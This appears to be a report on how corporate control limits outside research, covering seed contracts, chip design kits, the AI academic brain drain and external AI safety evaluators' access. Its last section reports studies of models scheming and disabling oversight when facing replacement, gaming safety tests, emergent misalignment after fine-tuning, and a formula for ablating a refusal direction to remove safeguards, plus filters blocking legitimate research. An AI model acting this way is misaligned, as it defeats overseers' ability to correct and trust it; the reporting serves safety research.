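Patents on genes seem to have done less harm than Celera's contracts. A study by Bhaven Sampat and Williams found that gene patents had no effect on later research. This may be because a patent makes the gene's sequence public and many academic scientists ignored the patents, whereas Celera's terms restricted the data itself. If so, contracts and withheld data are a bigger obstacle than patents for outsiders who want to study a company's work.

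### Seed that scientists could buy but not study

Anyone could buy a Huawei phone and take its chip apart. Genetically modified seed was also on sale, but American buyers had to accept an agreement that generally banned research on it. A scientist could ask the seed company for permission, but the company could refuse, or ask to approve the results before publication. The terms of service for AI models can also restrict research.

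In February 2009, 26 university entomologists who worked on corn pests complained to the EPA, which regulates crops engineered to produce insecticides. They wrote that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions" about these crops, and warned that the agency's scientific advisers were getting too little data from public researchers. They kept their names out of the public file because nearly all of them needed the companies' cooperation to do their work.

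Ken Ostlie, an entomologist at the University of Minnesota, told the *New York Times* that in 2007 three companies had allowed him to compare how well their corn resisted rootworms, a major pest. The next year one of them, Syngenta, withdrew its permission, and the study had to stop. A ban on comparisons hurts farmers in particular, because they are unlikely to learn from a company's own tests that a rival's seed works better.

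The companies had some reasons to control research. They wanted to protect their inventions, and the EPA held them responsible for making sure people grew the crops in ways that slowed the spread of resistant insects. But these reasons hardly justify stopping a university from measuring how well a product on general sale works.

After meetings with the scientists, the American Seed Trade Association published principles later in 2009. Under these, companies would sign general agreements with universities so that researchers could study seed already on the market and publish the results without asking permission for each project. The principles were voluntary and did not cover seed still in development, when independent results would be most useful to a regulator.

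In the journal *GM Crops* in 2010, Thomas Sappington and several of the entomologists involved described the new arrangement as promising, but it depended on each company writing the principles into its own agreements. In 2013 the journalist Nathanael Johnson reported in *Grist* that access had improved considerably for scientists at the large agricultural universities, but that people elsewhere could still have difficulty getting it.

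In 2011, in an important independent study, Aaron Gassmann and colleagues at Iowa State University reported that rootworms in some Iowa fields had become resistant to Monsanto's engineered corn. But they had collected the insects in 2009, so the new principles don't explain why the work began. Nobody has compared seed research before and after the agreement the way Murray and colleagues did for mice, so the evidence that the agreement worked comes mostly from the people involved.

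### Whether weaker control discourages research

Companies may do less research if they expect to lose control of the results. Outsiders would then have better access to a smaller body of work, and could end up worse off.

Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2021), in *(When) Does Patent Protection Spur Cumulative Research Within Firms?*, set out this argument in a simple model. A company has made a discovery and is deciding how much more research, *r*, to do on it. Each unit of research adds *v* to the discovery's value, and the company keeps a share *k* of that. The research costs ½*cr*², so each further unit costs more than the last. The company's profit is

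*kvr* − ½*cr*²

One more unit of research earns the company *kv* and costs it *cr*, so the company stops when the two are equal, at *r* = *kv*/*c*. If weaker patents cut the company's share from 50 per cent to 40 per cent, it does a fifth less research.

To test this, Arora and colleagues studied discoveries that American companies had both published and patented between 1990 and 2015. Some of these companies learned, after receiving a patent, that somebody else had already applied for one on a similar invention. Courts interpret a company's patent more narrowly in that case. The researchers compared papers whose patents had been weakened this way with other papers from the same company. The patents behind those other papers also faced a similar rival patent, but the rival's application came later and did not weaken them.

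When a patent became weaker, the company's own scientists cited the matching paper 19 per cent less. This is good evidence that companies respond to losing protection, although some may have moved their scientists to another project rather than cut research overall. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in the published version. The drop was larger in industries where companies rarely buy and sell patents, according to the working paper.

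Citations from outside the company did not change, so in this case weaker patent protection reduced the company's research without bringing in anyone else. But narrowing a patent is very different from offering a free licence, because outsiders may not notice the change and get no teaching, samples or data with it.

Bell Labs kept growing after the 1956 decree, and its staff increased by half between 1955 and 1965. AT&T patented only slightly less than Watzinger and colleagues would have expected without the decree. It cited its own older patents less, but other companies' additional citations more than made up for the drop. AT&T also moved more of its research into telecommunications, the only business it could still enter.

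AT&T is a weak test of the incentive argument because telephone customers paid for much of its research and the decree still let the company charge for future patents. Watzinger and colleagues say it would be surprising if other companies reacted as mildly.

The 1984 break-up affected AT&T more. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that it reduced patenting by AT&T and the companies split from it by 24 per cent, or about 107 patents a year. Patenting elsewhere rose by far more, and the number of these companies' most important patents did not fall. But patents are a poor measure of basic science, and the estimate covers only the years to 1990, before Bell Labs' papers fell sharply under Lucent.

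Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that invention in Germany rose by 28 per cent in fields where the United States had licensed German patents. One explanation is that new American competitors pushed German firms to invent more. In the mouse study, Murray and colleagues found that easier access did not reduce the number of new engineered mice. This is less surprising than the German result, because university scientists make many of these mice for their own research and don't rely on royalties.

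Most of these cases are limited as evidence because the companies had already done the research when the terms changed. AT&T had already invented the transistor, and German firms had patented their dyes before the war. If a government opened up company technology every few years, companies would expect it and might invest less from the start. They might also stop applying for patents and keep more of their work secret, which would leave outsiders with less than before. The natural experiments can't show how large these effects would be.

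The risk is smaller when a company gives up control over research but keeps its commercial income. The NIH agreements gave academic scientists access to DuPont's mice while companies still had to pay. The seed companies' agreements with universities were similar, since farmers kept buying the seed. A company could still lose sales if independent tests showed its product was worse than claimed, but that is hardly a reason to protect it from testing.

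## Where students learn when companies own the equipment

Easier access to DuPont's mice drew newcomers into the research, but universities had to train them first. Companies can make training harder by hiring the professors who would have taught the next class and by owning the equipment, data or design files that students would have practised on.

Neither problem is inevitable. German dye companies led their field for decades while the universities that trained their chemists flourished.

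### Professors and dye makers

Students, money and research problems moved between the dye companies and the universities. Adolf Baeyer, a professor in Munich, had been working on the blue dye indigo since the 1860s and synthesised it in 1880. BASF and its rival Hoechst bought the rights, but his method cost too much to use in a factory. BASF began selling synthetic indigo only in 1897, using a method that Karl Heumann, a professor in Zurich, had found in 1890.

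Companies also paid for training directly. In 1883 the dye maker Bayer took on three young chemists and paid for them to do more university research before they started work. One of them, Carl Duisberg, later ran the company and raised money from industry for chemistry teaching.

Professors could earn fees and royalties from companies while keeping their university posts, so they went on teaching. Their students could practise on much the same equipment as company chemists, because organic chemistry needed glassware and chemicals more than costly machines. Professors could also examine the companies' products. When BASF launched the red dye eosin in 1874 without disclosing what it was made of, August Wilhelm Hofmann, a professor in Berlin, analysed a sample and published its composition the next year.

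The companies mostly wanted organic chemists, and critics such as the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald complained that universities were neglecting other branches of chemistry. But the professors didn't always do what industry asked. In the 1890s industrialists campaigned for a state examination because they thought graduates' general training was patchy, and the professors set up their own instead.

### How students came to have chips made

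Chip design was much harder to teach. Kuan and West (2020) report in *Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence* that in the 1970s a few large companies both designed and made chips, and that each wrote design files only its own factory could use. A student could learn the physics of transistors but had no way to design a chip and find out whether it worked.

Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory changed this with a textbook they wrote in 1978 and 1979. A factory can't print lines that are too thin or too close together, and every factory had its own long list of limits. Mead and Conway replaced these lists with a short set of rules that stated each limit as a multiple of one length, λ (lambda), which depended on how precisely the factory could work. Metal wires, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide and 3λ apart.

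If λ is 3 micrometres, the narrowest metal wire is 9 micrometres wide. When a better factory reduces λ to 1.5 micrometres, the same drawing still works, with wires 4.5 micrometres wide and a chip a quarter of the area. The simplified rules wasted some space, which would have mattered to a company selling millions of chips. But students could learn them in a few weeks without knowing how the factory worked.

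Students also needed somebody to make their chips. Preparing a production run costs about the same whether the silicon wafer carries one design or 80, so sharing a run makes each design far cheaper. If a run costs $50,000 (an invented figure), each of 80 designs costs $625. Conway tried sharing a run with a class at MIT in 1978, and Hewlett-Packard made the students' chips. The next year she extended it to 12 universities, where 124 people designed 82 projects. They had their chips 29 days after the design deadline.

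From 1981 a permanent service called MOSIS, at the University of Southern California, did the same job with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. It made chips for university classes for free, at first with support from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and later with profits from its commercial customers. Thousands of students designed a chip, sent it to MOSIS and tested the result as a normal part of their engineering degree. Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford also used MOSIS to make early versions of the simplified processors that later spread through the industry.

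By the late 1980s new companies called foundries were making chips for anyone with a design, and many design companies without factories followed. Kuan and West argue that public money was important because the established manufacturers had little reason to separate design from production, which would let in competitors. Their history covers one industry and has no comparison case, so the separation might have come later even without DARPA. The effect on teaching is clearer, because students could not have paid for their own production runs.

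### Why academic chip research became difficult

MOSIS stopped making free chips for classes in 2020. It had also dropped the old manufacturing process that many class projects used. In 2021 the NSF began a series of meetings on chip education. Guthaus, Batten and colleagues concluded in *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023) that academic research on chip design had become "very difficult".

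A modern chip designer needs a process design kit, the set of files that describes what a particular factory process can make and how its transistors behave. Foundries keep the kits for their newest processes confidential because rivals could learn a lot from them. Kits for older processes are easier to get, but journals and conferences generally won't publish results from outdated technology. A professor therefore needs either a company's permission or a research question for which old technology is good enough.

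Getting permission means signing a confidentiality agreement, and universities often refuse because the terms cover who owns inventions, who is liable and which students may see the files. Some foundries make researchers wait a year before switching to a competitor's similar process. Many won't supply the full kit until a team has committed to making a chip, but the team can't tell whether its idea suits the process until it has the kit. Because of export controls, some teachers have had to run two versions of one course, with the real kit for some students and an imaginary process for others, depending on nationality, visa or even where a student was that week.

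The university then has to pay to have the chip made. For processes of about 16 nanometres and below, the smallest area some services sell is 2 by 2 millimetres, which costs close to $100,000. In the five years before the report, American universities completed only about 30 design projects at 22 and 16 nanometres. Students at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon could have chips made on a fairly recent TSMC process because companies subsidised the manufacturing. Most universities don't have such connections with companies, and many have no chip design course at all.

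Guthaus and colleagues mostly teach chip design, and they were asking for public money. Their evidence that enrolment has fallen is what professors told a panel, not a count. They also acknowledge that software jobs often pay better and are easier to enter, so students might have chosen software even if every design kit had been public. The contract terms and prices are less open to dispute, and they are enough to keep most students from practising on current technology.

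### What companies and governments did for chip students

American chip companies had worried about training long before this. In 1982 a group that included IBM and Intel founded the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), which pools members' money to pay for university research. Members share the results and compete only on the products they later develop from them.

*Semiconductor Research Corporation* (Logar, Anadon and Narayanamurti, 2014) credits the corporation (SRC) with supporting university research for more than 30 years and training thousands of graduate students for jobs at its member companies. The paper relies on interviews and SRC's own documents. Some of those students would have found other funding, so SRC added fewer engineers than the total suggests, though how many fewer is unknown. The members choose research that meets industry's needs, and a student whose project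 none of them wants has to look for funding elsewhere.

North Carolina State University and Arizona State University have also tried to get around the confidential design kits by producing free kits for fictional processes that behave roughly like real ones. Students can use them to learn the software and compare designs, but no factory can make the chips they design. The kits' models also aren't accurate enough for realistic research on analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals such as sound or radio.

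Google and the American manufacturer SkyWater went further and released a free kit for a real 130-nanometre process, which was about 20 years old. Google paid for production runs organised by a company called Efabless, and anyone with a public design could apply. Each run had room for 40 projects, which Efabless chose by lottery. Efabless ran out of money and closed in 2025. TSMC has offered universities a 16-nanometre teaching kit since 2023, which is an improvement, though TSMC still sets the terms.

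The Belgian research centre imec has tried to put universities ahead of the industry. In 2024 it released a design kit for a future 2-nanometre process, and it scheduled a second kit for November 2025. Universities can get the kits free through Europractice, a European service that supplies design tools and shared production runs. Mehdi Tahoori of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, also a guest professor at imec, says that useful research on computer design had become nearly impossible without direct access to the technology. But the new kits contain predictions about processes that are still in development. Students can use them to simulate a chip but can't have it made, so they can't discover the mistakes that a simulation misses.

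### Where AI doctorates go

AI departments have the opposite problem from chip departments. Plenty of people want to study AI, but companies hire many of those who could teach it. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry hired 21 per cent of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities in 2004 and nearly 70 per cent in 2020. Companies in the life sciences took about 30 to 40 per cent of PhDs over the same period, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*. Company hiring of AI professors from American computer science departments also rose eightfold after 2006.

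The shift towards industry now seems to have stopped. In 2022, 70.7 per cent of new AI PhDs went to industry and 20 per cent to academia, according to AI Index figures cited in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and that all of the growth went to academia.

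The index also describes the share going to industry as flat, but if academia took all the growth, that share must have fallen, and it was probably the number that stayed flat. For example, if 71 of 100 graduates joined companies in 2022 and 71 of 122 did in 2024, industry's share would have fallen from 71 to 58 per cent. Some of the additional academic jobs are probably temporary research posts, and people in those may still leave for companies later.

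*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched scientific papers to US Census employment records to follow the careers of 42,000 AI researchers. In 2001, 48 per cent of them worked in industry, and by 2019, 68 per cent did. Researchers who permanently left academia wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year and obtained about six times as many patents. Earlier studies tracked people through their papers, so they tended to lose track of those who left. The census records still cover people after they leave, but the study includes only those who published at least once.

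Pay is an obvious reason to leave academia. The top 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, after adjusting for inflation. The figure at universities rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. Sternlicht (2025), *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, reports that even new PhD graduates were getting offers in the high six figures and sometimes seven.

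Companies also hire the people universities would most like to keep. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to leave, and that their work tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards. The study estimated that researchers about five years into their careers whose papers were among the most cited were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the next year as researchers ten years into their careers with average citations (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*).

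That ratio compares two extremes and combines the effects of age and reputation. It also doesn't show how many people left. If one veteran in 2,000 moves each year, a rate 100 times higher would still leave 19 in 20 young stars at their universities. An earlier paper, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), found that people working on deep learning, the method behind the recent advances, were much more likely to move than other AI researchers, so universities were losing teachers fastest in the subject students most needed to learn.

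### What happened to the students of professors who left

The best evidence on students comes from Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*. They identified 211 AI professors who left North American universities, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took company jobs and 62 left to start their own companies. They also looked at 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found AI companies. If professors pass on knowledge that founders need, universities that lost more professors should later produce fewer founders.

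A graduating class produced nearly 5 per cent fewer AI founders when departures of tenured professors four to six years earlier were one standard deviation higher. The founders it did produce raised about 20 per cent, or $1.66 million, less in early funding. The effect was stronger when the professors worked on deep learning or came from a top-ten department, and for students with a master's degree or doctorate. Departures of untenured professors had no significant effect.

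Gofman and Jin found no drop in the number of doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships at universities that were losing professors, which suggests that good students were not avoiding those universities. A local economic slump that hurt both the university and its graduates' companies is also an unlikely explanation, because 87 per cent of the founders started their companies in another city, and the professors' departures affected these founders more. The same universities did not produce fewer founders of other information technology companies, so a general decline there is unlikely too.

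The timing of the departures fits less well. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, which Gofman and Jin attribute to students having already learned something from the professor. That makes sense for doctoral students, but a student on a two-year master's course would usually have arrived too late to learn from a professor who left three years before graduation.

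The number of founders lost was also small. The sample averages about two founders per university every three years, so a 5 per cent drop means the average university loses one founder every 30 years. But the study did not follow students who went into research or teaching, where losing a good supervisor might matter more.

Universities often let a professor work for a company part-time, hoping to keep some of the teaching. Gofman (2021) reports in *The AI brain drain* that students fared worse under this arrangement than when the professor left completely. A part-time professor has less time for students but still occupies the post, so the university can't hire a full-time replacement. The most prominent professors were also the most likely to get such arrangements, which could explain some of the difference. Gofman found no measurable effect on start-ups when a university replaced a departed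 professor with someone of similar standing. This suggests that universities can undo much of the harm if they can afford good replacements.

German chemistry professors could work with companies for years without leaving their students. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes a similar ideal, in which professors spend time in industry and bring what they learn back to the classroom. But he expects most colleagues now on leave at AI companies to stay there, according to 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. He says it would be very hard to give up a company's computers to work with graduate students who have very little equipment. The census study offers some support for his expectation, since about 70 per cent of the researchers who moved were still at companies five years later, 爱范儿 reports.

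### What students can do with a university's computers

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, compared the hardware used for 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Teams with a company author reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic teams. About 30 per cent of the company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team.

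Researchers mostly train AI models on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Brookings reports that Canadian academics' requests for time on their national GPUs grew 25-fold after 2013, and that in recent years the national service could meet only about 20 per cent of demand. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in 2024. The academics could typically use one to eight GPUs at a time, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at 3 out of 5 or lower.

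The same researchers showed that people can do more with a small computing budget than is often assumed. The developers of Pythia-1B, a small language model, trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, using 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues found a way to train it with 72 GPU-days, on four GPUs over 18 days, which is a manageable wait for a doctoral student. But the largest models need thousands of GPUs for months, so a similar improvement would still leave them beyond a student's reach.

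Besiroglu and colleagues point out that money is only part of the difficulty. Training a large model means dividing the work among many machines and keeping it going when some of them fail. Companies have specialist engineers for this, while doctoral students usually work alone or in small groups. So even a student who wins a large grant of computing time may have nobody nearby who knows how to use it.

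Open-weight models have made up for some of this. After Google released its language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers that studied or used it rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Students can measure what happens inside such a model, change its weights, retrain it on a small set of examples, or test how easily its safeguards can be removed. Students of chipmaking have nothing comparable, because no company gives away a working chip factory. But AI students learn more about finished models than about building them, and they depend on companies to keep releasing models.

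Some universities still train their own large models. Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, a language model whose data, methods and weights are all public. A Stanford doctoral student developed Marin 32B, another open model, with computing time from a Google programme for researchers. So students can still learn to train a large model if they have access to a national supercomputer or a company's help. In the United States, a government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on shared computers and data for researchers, while Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025.

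Students at universities also see new models late. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, note that OpenAI's researchers work with models months ahead of those the public can use. A student may start a year-long project on a problem that company staff have already moved past.

Universities still produce a lot of AI research. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and found that academic institutions contributed the most. Papers with both university and company authors were rarer than they would have been if authors had chosen collaborators at random. Some shortfall is expected because most people write with nearby colleagues, but the result does suggest that joint papers give few students a way into company laboratories.

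### Training inside companies

Companies also train researchers, sometimes better than universities could. Conway was a Xerox employee when she taught her course at MIT. Bell Labs started a graduate-level programme for its new engineers in 1948, and from 1972 it paid for doctorates for students from minority groups that had few scientists. Google began a year-long residency in 2016 that taught deep learning to people who often had no doctorate in the subject. An intern at an AI company can learn to run experiments on a scale no university supervisor could offer.

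Universities gain from this training when people come back. Steven Chu joined Bell Labs in 1978, where he did the work on cooling atoms with lasers that later won him a Nobel Prize, and moved to Stanford in 1987 to teach. Bell Labs published most of its physics, so a scientist who left could continue the same research and discuss it with students. Someone who leaves an AI company today may have to keep the most useful things they learned secret.

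Training at a company doesn't necessarily stop people from criticising it. Lydia Sohn, one of the physicists who exposed the duplicated graphs in Jan Hendrik Schön's work at Bell Labs, had been a postdoctoral researcher there. When she helped expose them, she was at Princeton and her career no longer depended on Bell Labs.

Some have even published criticism while still on the payroll. In 2018 Timnit Gebru, then a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft, and Joy Buolamwini of MIT tested three companies' software for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women. Two years later Gebru was at Google, which objected to a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. This paper questioned the technology on which Google was building its business, rather than one product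 among several. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

Professors who move to companies may face similar pressure. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors within about three months to study AI's effect on jobs. Their research is meant for decision-makers in government and business, and some observers worry that corporate backing will distort it. It is too early to tell whether it has. A company can influence research without changing the results by deciding which questions its staff have time to study.

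Contracts can keep people quiet after they leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecast AI's development, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the promise. Those it released still had to keep its technical secrets, so they could say that a safety test was poor but might not be free to publish the details that would prove it.

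## What access external AI safety researchers have

External safety researchers study a developer's AI models without working for the developer. Some are third-party evaluators, whom the developer invites or pays to test a model, but most have no arrangement with the company. What they can learn depends on how much access the developer allows, from the public chat window to records of how its own staff use the model.

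### From the chat window to the company's records

Researchers who have access only to the public product can test what ordinary users experience. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had journalists at 22 public broadcasters ask ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news. Roughly 3,000 answers were assessed, and 45 per cent had at least one significant problem, most often with sources. This kind of study can show that a product misleads people, but it can't separate the model's effect from that of the search tool and hidden instructions the company has added. Typing questions by hand is also too slow to catch rare failures.

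A programming interface, or API, lets researchers use software to send questions to a model. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, researchers need about 30,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. An API also lets them build test situations. In 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI models, gave six models a goal and then a reason to deceive, such as a memo saying that their developers planned to replace them. Five of the six schemed in at least one test, for example by disabling what they took to be oversight. Apollo could not read the hidden reasoning of one of the five, OpenAI's o1, so it had to judge that model by its actions and answers.

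Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. If such a model won't explain how to grow a virus, an outsider can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that these safeguards can hide what a model is capable of. Evaluators therefore need a version without them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, had one for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, according to a comment on the essay *Model access for third-parties*. Testing without safeguards gives a better estimate of what somebody could do with a stolen or jailbroken model, but evaluators still need the ordinary version to test how well the safeguards work.

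Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, allows outsiders to study how a small amount of training can undo a model's safety. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with undisclosed security holes. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave disturbing answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team could not look inside GPT-4o to find out why it had changed. OpenAI's researchers could, and later that year they traced much of the effect to an internal pattern associated with morally dubious characters.

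To look for such patterns, outsiders need white-box access, which means they can inspect or alter a model's internal numbers. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared the activity inside 13 open-weight chat models when they received harmful and harmless requests. In each model, one direction in that activity largely controlled whether it refused. If *x* is the list of numbers describing the model's activity at some point and *r* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the team replaced *x* with

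*x* − (*r* · *x*)*r*

This deletes only the part of *x* that lies along *r*. The models then complied with most harmful requests. Nobody could have established this from the models' answers alone, and the team had no way to check whether the leading closed models work the same way.

White-box access doesn't show researchers how a model was trained. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game safety tests. Training data and records can help researchers find out. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only an API, failed. Four teams is a very small sample, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of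 the weights from that of the data, but it is the most direct comparison of access levels so far.

The last level covers what happens inside the company. Evaluators used to test mainly a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses risks that arise earlier, when staff are already using the model, and that a model may behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. It adds that final testing could not have caught the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

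Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR used them to assess the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes. Even with this access, evaluators depend on the company to keep good records and show them the relevant ones.

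### Who has which access in late 2026

Anyone with an account can use the public products and most APIs, and developers offer fine-tuning for some models. Researchers with enough computing power can also run open-weight models themselves and inspect or modify their internals, though they usually can't see the training data.

OpenAI's researcher access programme gives successful applicants up to $1,000 in API credits. Anthropic also gives free credits for safety research, on the same models that its customers use. These programmes make research cheaper but don't give researchers deeper access. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that developers charge for), $1,000 buys about 67 million tokens, or 33,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each. A researcher could just afford the search for a one-in-10,000 failure. But an AI agent working for hours on a programming task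 might use 2 million tokens, so the same grant would pay for only 33 attempts.

Safeguards also hinder safety research. When *Model access for third-parties* suggested in mid-2026 that refusals weren't yet a problem for outside researchers, several of them disagreed in the comments. One wrote that filters against hacking had become a huge issue for work on controlling AI systems. Another, who does strategy research at Forethought, said Anthropic's Claude Fable blocked them fairly often while they were mostly reviewing documents. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that relax the hacking filters for approved organisations, but a commenter knew of no equivalent for the filters on AI research.

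A few invited organisations have much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company equipment and desks at Anthropic and can use some of its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

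In November OpenAI named four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Staff from the nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

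In September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. The pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The four organisations receive what OpenAI considers necessary for an agreed task. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. METR has also found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents.

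Government institutes are the other group with early access. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Since 2025 it has focused on national security, so it is less likely to study questions such as whether chatbots harm lonely teenagers.

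### How long evaluators get before a release

METR had about three weeks with GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the British institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four periods were shorter than the longest category in Charnock and colleagues' classification, which is more than 20 working days.

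A few days can be too short even to run existing tests. If a set of tests takes five days, evaluators with eight days can run it only once. If they then find that a software fault made the model fail half the tasks, they can't repeat the tests and may report that the model is less capable than it is. More time also lets them design tests for the particular model and try harder to bring out its abilities.

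Longer evaluations take up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The embedded pilots partly avoid this, because evaluators can start while the model is still in training.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on the deepest access any outside evaluator has described so far. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and whether AI was the cause. This matters for safety because models that speed up the development of better models could leave people little time to find and fix problems.

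*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that evaluators at METR interviewed Anthropic employees and analysed data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. The data included measurements from training, the computing power used, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research.

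Outsiders would have struggled to tell from public information that AI progress had accelerated. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had kept its old pace apart from one jump, but that this argument no longer works once he includes internal models.

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look too large. METR's staff disagreed about parts of the analysis.

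Readers can't settle these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz reports that the deletions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR could still state its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made deletions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

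Anthropic's reason is believable, since a rival that learned which changes to training had worked could copy them. But Anthropic alone decided how to weigh that risk against the public's interest in the evidence. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome rapid progress even if safety researchers don't. So it isn't obvious which result the company would have preferred.

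METR's access also let it check one of Anthropic's public statements. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the company's August report with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it found that the public report understated how much research was speeding up, and thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

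### Who chooses, who pays and who can delete

Developers choose nearly all of their evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid annoying the developer. In the discussion of *Model access for third-parties*, people disagreed about whether evaluators should reveal that they had special access to a model. One thought they should keep quiet so that other organisations wouldn't pester the developer, since outsiders were "relying solely on their goodwill". Another said it was clearly very bad if evaluators had agreed not to complain in public about access they hadn't been given.

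Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. It relies on donors, who it says pledged about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Goodfire is more commercial. Mowshowitz says its work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

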